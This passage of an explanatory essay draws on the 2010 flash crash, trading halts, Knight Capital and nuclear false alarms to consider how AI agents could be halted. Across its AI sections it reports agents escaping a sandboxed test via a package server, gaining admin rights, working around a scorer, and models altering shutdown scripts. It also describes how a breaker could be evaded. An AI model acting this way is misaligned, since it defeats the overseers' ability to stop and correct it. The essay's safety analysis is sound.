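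Sarao probably did not cause the crash by himself. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* quotes Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who studied the crash in *The Flash Crash* (2016), as finding it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused it. According to a legal commentary, FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, he spoofed habitually. The CFTC alleged that he used the software on more than 400 days, and almost all of them passed without a crash. Spoofing alone was therefore not enough to cause one. This is consistent with the CFTC's narrower claim that his orders worsened an imbalance on a day when buyers were already scarce.

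Investigators could have found Sarao earlier. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that they had the complete record of orders but did not look for spoofing. It took almost five years to publicly attribute part of the crash to Sarao. The automatic trading halt stopped the fall without requiring any information about him or Waddell & Reed.

### The rules that followed

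The United States already had a market-wide halt in 2010, but it required the Dow Jones index to fall by at least 10%, and late in the afternoon a 10% fall would not trigger it. The present rule, which took effect in 2013, compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. According to JD Supra's summary, a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% limit applies. If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, trading on Tuesday would stop at 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

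A halt in shares would achieve little if everyone could keep selling the index through futures. Futures exchanges generally halt contracts on broad share indexes at the same time as shares, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Futures also trade at night, when the share market is closed, and CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists separate limits for those hours, including a two-minute pause after a move of 3.5% within an hour. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news.

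Each share has a price band, and no exchange may carry out a trade outside it. The band is centred on the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, it extends 5% above and below that average for most of the day.

Suppose a share has averaged $40.00, so its band runs from $38.00 to $42.00. Heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $38.00. Trading may continue at that price for 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares offered at $38.00 within that time, normal trading resumes. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on all exchanges for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

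A share price can fall a long way without triggering a pause if it falls slowly. If the same share loses 40 cents every minute for half an hour, with trades spread evenly over time, it ends at $28.00, down 30%. The average price over the last five minutes is then about $29.00, which puts the bottom of the band at about $27.55. The market price is still above that, so trading continues. The designers accepted this because a steady fall may reflect bad news about the company. An AI halt that copied the rule would not stop an agent that did its damage gradually.

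### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 opened about 5% down, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. The bands for single securities triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. That is an average of almost three each, so many securities reopened only to stop again. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, were disrupted most. Dealers price a fund by adding up the prices of its shares, and they couldn't do this reliably while some of those shares were halted or had not yet opened. Some funds sold for far less than the shares they held were worth. The bands had worked as written on each security, but pauses in some securities disrupted trading in others. The exchanges later changed how they reopened halted securities.

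The market-wide rule had its first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, three times within six minutes of the opening. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index still closed 12% down on 16 March, though it never reached the 13% limit. The halt that day did not end the selling, and there was no reason it should have, since the pandemic was real. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market, but the exchanges were judging a rule they operate.

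### Knight Capital

A circuit breaker that measures prices may not detect a malfunction at a single firm. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, put new software on seven of its eight order servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new orders switched back on. The function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

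Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Its engineers then tried to repair the system during trading by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. The SEC's October 2013 order found that Knight had no adequate written procedure for such an event.

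The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If these built up evenly over 45 minutes, Knight passed the $2 million limit in about one second. The exchanges' price limits stopped little of the trading because the orders were spread over 154 companies, and most of their prices did not move far enough to trigger the limits. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

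### Can a breaker speed up a panic?

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell while they still can, and their sales can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January, the breaker's first day, closing after about six minutes of trading following the first halt. On 7 January it closed about two minutes after trading resumed, and the whole session had roughly a quarter of an hour of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

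*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, gives a mathematical model of how this can happen, based partly on borrowing. An investor with $100 of her own and $100 of borrowed money owns $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell a little after each fall to keep her debt under control. If a halt locks her in and the shares reopen 50% lower, she loses all $100 of her own money. She therefore sells before the halt, to more cautious investors who will pay less. In the model, a breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile, and makes them more likely to reach the limit.

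The model shows that the effect is possible but does not measure its size in a real market. China's experience is weaker evidence than it looks, because its two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so any further fall after the first halt was likely to reach the second. Chinese shares also kept falling later that month, after the breaker was removed. In the United States, 7% falls halted trading four times in March 2020, but prices never reached the next limit after trading resumed.

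Studies of pauses in single shares have had mixed results. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange interrupted price trends and helped traders arrive at a new price, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. The rule itself also changed how traders behaved before a pause. The objection is probably strongest when a limit is close and the halt it triggers is long, because traders have little reason to rush ahead of a five-second pause but good reason to rush ahead of one that lasts until the next day.

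### Proposals for automatic AI halts

The term "circuit breaker" has another meaning in AI research. In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues used it for a way of training a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful text. A trading-style breaker stops a running system from outside.

The system OpenAI is building to automatically end unattended tests comes close to this. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, borrows more directly from finance, proposing controlled markets where AI agents deal with one another under rules that include circuit breakers to contain a chain reaction. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the computer chips and lists what governments would need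 in order to restrict their use.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to manually bring it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement is among those postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the trigger would measure

Exchanges have an unusually good trigger for halting trading because a price is a single number that everyone sees at the same time, and a sudden fall is itself much of the harm. Few measurements of an AI system show harm as directly.

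A circuit breaker's limit is easy to set for a test that should be isolated from the internet, because the correct number of outside connections is zero. If a breaker had stopped OpenAI's test at the first unauthorised connection on 8 July, it would have acted about 76 hours before agents took any data from Hugging Face. But the agents reached the internet through a package server they were allowed to use, so a breaker that monitored only their own machines might not have tripped.

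For an agent that needs the web, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, a breaker might instead count commands sent to other people's servers or attempts to get past a refusal. Both can also occur in legitimate work, such as a security test that the server's owner requested. The more freedom an agent needs for its task, the harder it is to find a threshold that separates normal work from an emergency.

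A well-chosen limit can still fail if the agent learns it. A trader who knows the limit may sell early, and an agent that predicts a halt might hurry to finish or stay just below the limit for weeks. Nobody has shown that agents would do this routinely, but those in the Hugging Face attack did try to work around a scorer that they only imagined. Keeping the limit secret would make such planning harder, but it would also prevent honest customers from knowing when their service might stop.

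### Who controls the switch, and what it covers

The CME could stop the E-mini at once because every E-mini trade took place on its computers. An AI company has similar control over a model that runs only on its own servers, which makes it the natural choice to operate a circuit breaker. But it loses customers and revenue each time it halts a popular service, so it has a reason to set the limit that triggers a halt too high. Exchanges have the same incentive, but regulators approve their limits in advance.

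The breaker must be out of the agents' reach. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, reported experiments in which some models altered a script meant to shut them down. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights on the package server, so they might have been able to disable a breaker installed there. A breaker that runs on another machine and cuts off requests to the model would be harder to tamper with.

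A bigger problem is that a halt in one place may not apply elsewhere. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange used its own pauses to slow trading in particular shares, but other exchanges could continue to trade them. The price bands introduced later therefore apply to all exchanges. Similarly, an AI agent that loses access to one provider might continue through a second account, another company's model or a model that anyone can download. No rule currently requires other AI companies to follow one company's halt, and no company could enforce a halt on a downloaded model.

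### Stopping safely and starting again

During the CME's pause, traders could cancel their orders and reconsider while nothing irreversible happened. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to let it report what it is doing but block every action that affects the outside world. Even this can cause damage if it is badly timed. An agent moving patients' records between two databases might have deleted them from one but not yet written them to the other. Developers would have to divide such work into steps that either finish completely or do not happen at all, and keep the agent's own records so that investigators can read them.

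Some actions could also be reversed afterward, as the worst trades were in 2010. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes "rollbacks", tools that let people undo what an agent has done. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour before making them final, which would give people time to notice mistakes but would also delay every correct payment.

Markets can restart after a fixed time because traders bring new orders, and an auction turns those orders into a new price. A flaw in an AI system will still be there after a 15-minute halt, which is why OpenAI's restart in July failed within hours. Restarting a halted AI system should depend on finding and fixing the cause, but someone must have the power to approve an early restart if the system does essential work, such as sorting emergency calls.

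### False halts, deliberate halts and signals nobody shares

A false halt of five seconds does very little harm, which is one reason the CME could use a sensitive trigger. A hospital that loses its AI system for a day may have to send patients elsewhere. If a company's first few halts are false, its managers will want to raise the limit. One compromise, used in the American share market, is to pause trading briefly at first and close the market only after a much larger fall. An AI breaker could first block new agents for a few minutes, then block all actions if the warning persists, and shut down the model only after that.

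An attacker might also trip the breaker on purpose. Sarao misled other traders with orders he never meant to carry out, and an attacker could mislead an AI monitor in much the same way. If a provider halts its model worldwide after 1,000 suspicious requests in a minute, a blackmailer with 1,000 stolen accounts could cut off every hospital that relies on it, without breaking into any of them. Halting the suspicious accounts first would deny the blackmailer most of that power, but it would also delay the worldwide halt when the fault is in the model itself and affects all accounts at once.

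The price is the feature of markets that AI companies would find hardest to copy, because it combines all traders' actions into one public number. If a hostile group ran 50 agents at each of ten AI companies, and each company's circuit breaker tripped at 100, no breaker would trip even though the campaign had 500 agents. To catch it, the companies would have to count agents in the same way and send their counts to a common body within minutes. They would also have to recognise that the agents belonged together, although each company would hold only a tenth of the evidence.

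## Nuclear launch on warning and false alarms

Launch on warning is a posture in which a country can fire its nuclear missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the attack lands. Like a trading halt, it is a fast response prepared in advance, but a mistaken launch cannot be reversed as a mistaken halt can. The United States has had this option in its war plans since the late 1970s, and both American and Russian warning systems have given false alarms.

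### How many minutes a leader has

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators. A missile from a submarine near the coast could have arrived much sooner.

Detection uses up some of that time. Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust shortly after launch and give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) from the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. Radars in the far north detect the missiles later and give about 15 minutes. An early radar network for detecting submarine launches gave only three to seven minutes.

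Carrying out a launch order also takes time, and estimates vary widely. A study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, described by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed 15 minutes, most of it for crews to authenticate the order and act on it. Bruce Blair, who was a missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later criticized launch on warning, put the time at three minutes at most. A 1975 RAND report estimated that missiles would be at high altitude seven minutes after the president's decision. The table subtracts each estimate from the warning time.

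| Time to carry out the order | Minutes left after a satellite warning of 25 minutes | Minutes left after a radar warning of 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes (McDonnell Douglas) | 10 | 0 |
| 7 minutes (RAND) | 18 | 8 |
| 3 minutes (Blair) | 22 | 12 |

Officers have to assess the warning, reach the president and explain the options within the minutes that remain. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, put the president's share of that time at three to seven minutes. For a submarine launch, even Blair's figure leaves at most four minutes. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile fired from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took the call at four in the morning. In a record published with the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said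 the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

The American procedure in those years had three levels of conference call. Duty officers held a missile display conference to examine a detection. If they could not rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have added the president. By October 1980 nobody had called one for a real warning. Jimmy Carter had joined a simulated one in 1977, the first such exercise to involve a president, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

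### Why plan to launch so quickly?

Missiles in silos cannot move, so an enemy with accurate weapons might destroy most of them in a surprise attack. If the missiles are launched on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive, the attack hits empty silos. Harold Brown, who later became Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that this prospect would make a Soviet attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. On this view, having the option deters an attack, and it may be enough for the enemy to think a quick launch is possible. Ronald Reagan signed a directive saying that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners uncertain.

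In 1979 Odom advised cancelling the option because the warning systems were not good enough to establish that an attack was under way. He also noted that the American missiles would strike Soviet silos that were already empty, and that their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later. Another critique from the Carter administration was that, although a president could decide within minutes, policy should not force him to.

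The survival argument also depends on what other nuclear weapons a country has. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, calculated that if the United States lost all 450 of its land-based missiles, its submarines would still carry about 1,050 warheads. He thought it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. Officials answered that a president should keep every option, and that taking missiles off high alert could start a race to put them back on alert during a crisis. Wright replied that removing quick launch from the war plans would prevent such a race. His case is strong for a country whose submarines can hide, but a country that could lose nearly all its weapons in a first strike has more reason to launch early.

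### The training scenario of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into the live display. NORAD's computer passed the warning on to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

Defense Secretary Brown gave the official account in a memo to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The NORAD display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the satellites and radars, which were working normally, showed none. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes for the test data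 and eight minutes before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but both other accounts contradict this.

Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to Brown, no American nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Wright writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was drafting reassurances for Congress and the press.

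The best-known story about the alarm is second-hand. Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. If the episode lasted six to eight minutes, the three calls must have come very close together.

The cause is also uncertain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But after months of tests, NORAD's commander told the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

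Diplomacy started five days later, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviets answered that this reply was not satisfactory. The exchange came far too late to affect the alarm, and it may have left each government trusting the other a little less.

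### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command falsely showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and soon 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screens began showing missiles too, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific because its procedures required takeoff whenever a threat assessment conference met. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning.

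The officers on duty had suspected a fault from the start. The satellites and radars showed nothing, NORAD's own screen was clear, and the command posts were seeing different numbers at different times. NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The fault had already appeared for six seconds on 28 May. It returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to find the problem by running its equipment as it had on 3 June. A software fix installed after 3 June did not stop the false data, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

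Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought officials were too ready to blame a cheap chip. He argued that the same alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led officers to launch the bombers or do something worse. The senators' own findings partly support him. Even before the chip failed, the system had two design faults. NORAD could not see what its computer was sending to the other posts, and its test messages had the same format as a report of a real attack.

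### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked these reports. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana when the sun, the base and the satellite happened to be in line.

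Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that he also distrusted the new satellites, and that the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The length of the alarm is less certain than its cause, but the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes of warning and the radars about 15, so the radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack about 15 minutes after the first report.

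In a 2022 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Pavel Podvig, a co-author of the 2000 article, doubted that Petrov had prevented a nuclear war. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. Even if none had, he argues, Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before firing. On a warning alone, they would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. Blair, however, believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the sensors improved. Most of the Soviet records that could settle the question remain closed.

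Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise for insisting to his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites' designers were proud that computers assessed the signals, and Petrov had to contradict the computer without knowing what his superiors would do.

### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a research rocket off Norway's northern coast looked like a four-stage missile to Russian radar operators. Wright (2015) explains in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that it resembled a submarine-launched American Trident missile and that its path suggested a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Such an explosion could blind Russian radar before a larger attack.

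Norway had announced the launch about a month earlier, but the radar crews never received the notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The Nuclear Museum says the most likely reason was a bureaucratic error.

The operators alerted a duty general, who passed the alarm to the highest levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that the alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and that the Russians believed for a few minutes that a missile was coming towards them. The rocket's path showed that it was instead heading for Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic.

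It is hard to judge how close this came to disaster because Russia has never officially disclosed the details, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes. Russia Matters has collected the conflicting accounts. Officers claimed in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that they quickly saw the rocket posed no danger. They may have had a motive, because a planned reorganisation threatened their service and the incident let them show Yeltsin how useful they were. Another account suggests that Yeltsin mentioned the briefcase on purpose, to remind the West of Russia's strength. PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War* found little, if any, hard evidence of the "dead hand" system that some people feared might have launched missiles automatically.

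### Hawaii's 38 minutes

False warnings to the public can be slow to correct. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent phones across the state an alert that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. Officials knew within minutes that there was no missile, but they took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because they had no message ready for a false alarm. An intercontinental missile could have reached its target in that time. A standing protocol for AI emergencies would need prepared messages for both issuing and withdrawing a warning.

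### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Even a very good sensor gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99% of attacks, and on days without an attack it gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is

(chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + chance of no attack × false alarm rate).

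Over a million days, attacks occur on about 100, and the sensor detects 99 of them. It also gives about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 days. So 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms are real, or about 9%.

If a second sensor of the same quality is added, it fails independently of the first, and only days when both give an alarm count, the pair detects about 98 of the 100 attacks. Both give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, so a joint alarm is real about 99% of the time. The pair misses only slightly more attacks than a single sensor, two in 100 instead of one.

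The probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on how rare attacks are, which nobody can measure. If the chance of an attack is one in a million a day, an alarm from one sensor is real about 0.1% of the time, and an alarm from both sensors is real only about half the time. American records suggest that false signals can be common. In 1979, duty officers held 78 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America, or about one every five days. They held another 69 in the first half of 1980. None of the detections in either period was an attack.

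### Why independent checks are hard to get

The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That is true only if nothing can fool both sensors at once. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that also fools the other sensor, the example above produces about 100 shared false alarms in a million days instead of one. About 49% of the alarms on which both sensors agree would then be real.

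American designers tried to make the sensors independent. Satellites detect heat and radars detect a solid object, so sunlight on a cloud should not fool both. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers that combined or transmitted the sensors' data, not in the sensors themselves. During the 1979 alarm, an officer who asked another command post whether it saw the attack too might have heard yes, because both screens drew on the same computer. The independent check came from the direct lines to the sensors. The 1980 fault was easier to recognise because it produced random numbers, whereas the 1979 software produced a realistic attack.

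The Soviet satellites had a similar weakness, because another satellite looking from the same angle might have seen the same reflection. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite with a very different view of the American bases the following year.

AI monitoring could have the same problem. A company might use two AI monitors to watch its agents, but if both run on the same model, they may miss the same attack or misread the same harmless behaviour. Better evidence would come from something that works differently, such as a count of network connections or a phone call to the organisation that seems to be under attack.

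For an intercontinental missile, the northern radars confirm the satellites' report 10 to 15 minutes later, which is about half the warning time. This confirmation raises confidence from 9% to 99%, but waiting for it may use up most of the time available to act.

### Fast steps should be reversible

Strategic Air Command dealt with false alarms in 1980 by matching each step to the evidence. It started the bombers' engines within two minutes, on data it knew were ambiguous, because crews could switch them off. Bombers can also turn back after takeoff, but missiles can't be recalled, and around 1960 White House planners already doubted that any president should launch them on the basis of a warning system alone. Similarly, the less time people have to respond to an AI emergency, the easier their response should be to undo.

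If an alarm has a 9% chance of being real and the response would work, responding is worthwhile only when a real emergency would cost more than about ten times as much as a mistaken response. Suppose a monitor reports that an AI agent is copying itself to outside computers, and that this would cause $10 million of damage if it were really happening. Pausing the agent costs $100,000, so the company should pause it immediately. Deleting the model and every backup would cost $200 million, so the company should not do that even if the alarm were certain to be real, as long as a pause would stop the copying.

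Blocking an account, disconnecting a server and holding back payments are easier to reverse than a cyberattack on the suspected source. Hugging Face's first ideas about who had attacked it were wrong, so anyone who had retaliated in the first few days would probably have hit the wrong target.

Reversible steps also carry risks. After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, which could then alarm the Americans. A US defense official could say only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. Similarly, a government that suddenly cuts its data links with a rival may appear to be preparing an attack, so it should explain the step as it takes it.

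Repeated false alarms also make people slower to respond. Brown told Carter he was determined that false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. Strategic Air Command afterwards changed its procedure so that it would no longer start engines on a single indication. According to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), it would first wait for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for data directly from the sensors.

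### When waiting is the worse mistake

Supporters of launch on warning would object that this rule assumes a reversible step is available and sufficient. Starting the bombers' engines does not protect missiles in their silos, and if the attack is real, a president who waits for certainty loses those missiles.

Some AI emergencies could present the same choice. Suppose an agent is copying itself through a company's network and the number of copies doubles every five minutes. A check that takes 15 minutes would leave eight times as many copies to find. If the agent has also gained control of the tools for pausing it, staff may have to wipe the servers, destroying customers' data and the evidence of what happened. If the copies could soon spread beyond anyone's reach, a 9% chance that the alarm is real may justify wiping the servers at once, without waiting for a second monitor to agree.

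The best answer to this objection is to prepare before an emergency begins, so that waiting is less dangerous. A president who knows that the country's nuclear submarines will survive an attack has less reason to fire on a warning. One witness said that Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the early 1960s, insisted that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. A hospital can prepare for an AI emergency by keeping backups that no AI agent can reach and training its staff to work without the system.

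These preparations would not help with harm that cannot be repaired, such as the release of a dangerous virus from an automated laboratory. If the only way to prevent the release were to destroy the laboratory's samples, someone would have to decide whether to do so on weak evidence, and a mistake could destroy years of research. The laboratory should settle in advance how much evidence is enough and who may give the order, because there may be no time to agree on either after an alarm.

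## Authority delegated in advance: nuclear weapons and the hijackings of 11 September 2001

In the 1950s American planners faced the danger that a Soviet attack on Washington might kill the president before anyone could ask him for a decision. A faster launch procedure could not remove that danger, so Dwight Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons without a fresh order, an arrangement known as pre-delegated authority. On 11 September 2001 American air defence had no such permission to shoot down hijacked airliners, and the order to do so reached the responsible command post 28 minutes after the last of them had crashed.

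### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower began with air defence forces, approving instructions in late 1956 that let them use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved wider guidelines in May 1957 and instructions to individual commanders in late 1959, according to the chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons when an emergency left no time to get a decision from the president or a successor.

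Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that commanders could answer with nuclear weapons: a submarine firing missiles at the United States, an attack on a major American force, a major assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. Commanders could not use nuclear weapons in a skirmish, but they did not have to wait for the enemy to use them first. If Soviet-bloc tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself. Eisenhower accepted this because he expected the threat of early nuclear use to deter the Soviet Union from attacking.

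The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or a successor. A February 1957 draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, restricted commanders to the weapons and military targets that were necessary and required them to report to the president immediately. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of retaliating aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that Eisenhower also did not want these commanders to pass the authority further down, for example to the general leading the Seventh Army in Europe. He insisted that commanders know a nuclear attack on the United States had really happened before retaliating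 for it, and a dead telephone line to Washington would not have been enough evidence.

Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would hear of them anyway and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. But secrecy also weakened the policy, because instructions that Soviet leaders did not know about could not deter them from trying to prevent retaliation by killing the president. The public did not learn of the instructions until the early 1980s.

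### Changes under Kennedy and Johnson

John F. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, although his aide McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a commander facing a large Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. The instructions were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Three months after the crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

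A worse flaw than the one McNamara described was that the plan called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was accidental or conventional, and even if one of the two countries had nothing to do with it. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) includes notes of a meeting on 14 October 1968 at which Johnson's advisers explained the plan. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, the national security adviser. The advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

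A commander's authority to act would have ended as soon as he could reach the president or a successor, but the instructions granting that authority went uncorrected for about nine years. Burr could not establish why.

Even the line of succession was unclear. According to notes from Johnson's March 1964 briefing, the decision would pass from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara. But there was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency.

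It is still unknown whether any delegation survives. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, concluded that it continued at least through the late 1980s. Unnamed sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said in 1998 that some elements remained.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave this difficulty its usual name, the always/never dilemma, in his 1992 book Guarding the Guardians. Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, but many measures that help with one goal harm the other. A lock that needs a code from Washington prevents a rogue launch, but also a legitimate one if Washington has been destroyed.

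Some invented numbers show the trade. Suppose that in a war each commander has a 50% chance of surviving with working communications, and that in a crisis each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack has begun. With one authorised commander, the chance that someone can retaliate is 50% and the chance of a mistaken launch is 1%. With seven commanders, the figures are

1 − 0.5^7 = 99.2% and 1 − 0.99^7 = 6.8%.

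Retaliation becomes almost certain, and a mistaken launch becomes nearly seven times as likely. This calculation assumes that the commanders fail independently, but one bomb on a shared communications centre could cut off several of them at once, and one false report could mislead them all.

The Soviet Union tried to deal with the same problem in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. According to the best-known account, David Hoffman's The Dead Hand (2009), leaders would have switched it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the military leadership failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could have fired rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. A leader who trusted such a system would have had less reason to launch on warning. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered and rejected a fully automatic version, but much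 of the evidence comes from former officers' recollections. It is uncertain how much discretion the crew would have had, and in what form Russia operates the system today.

### The morning of 11 September

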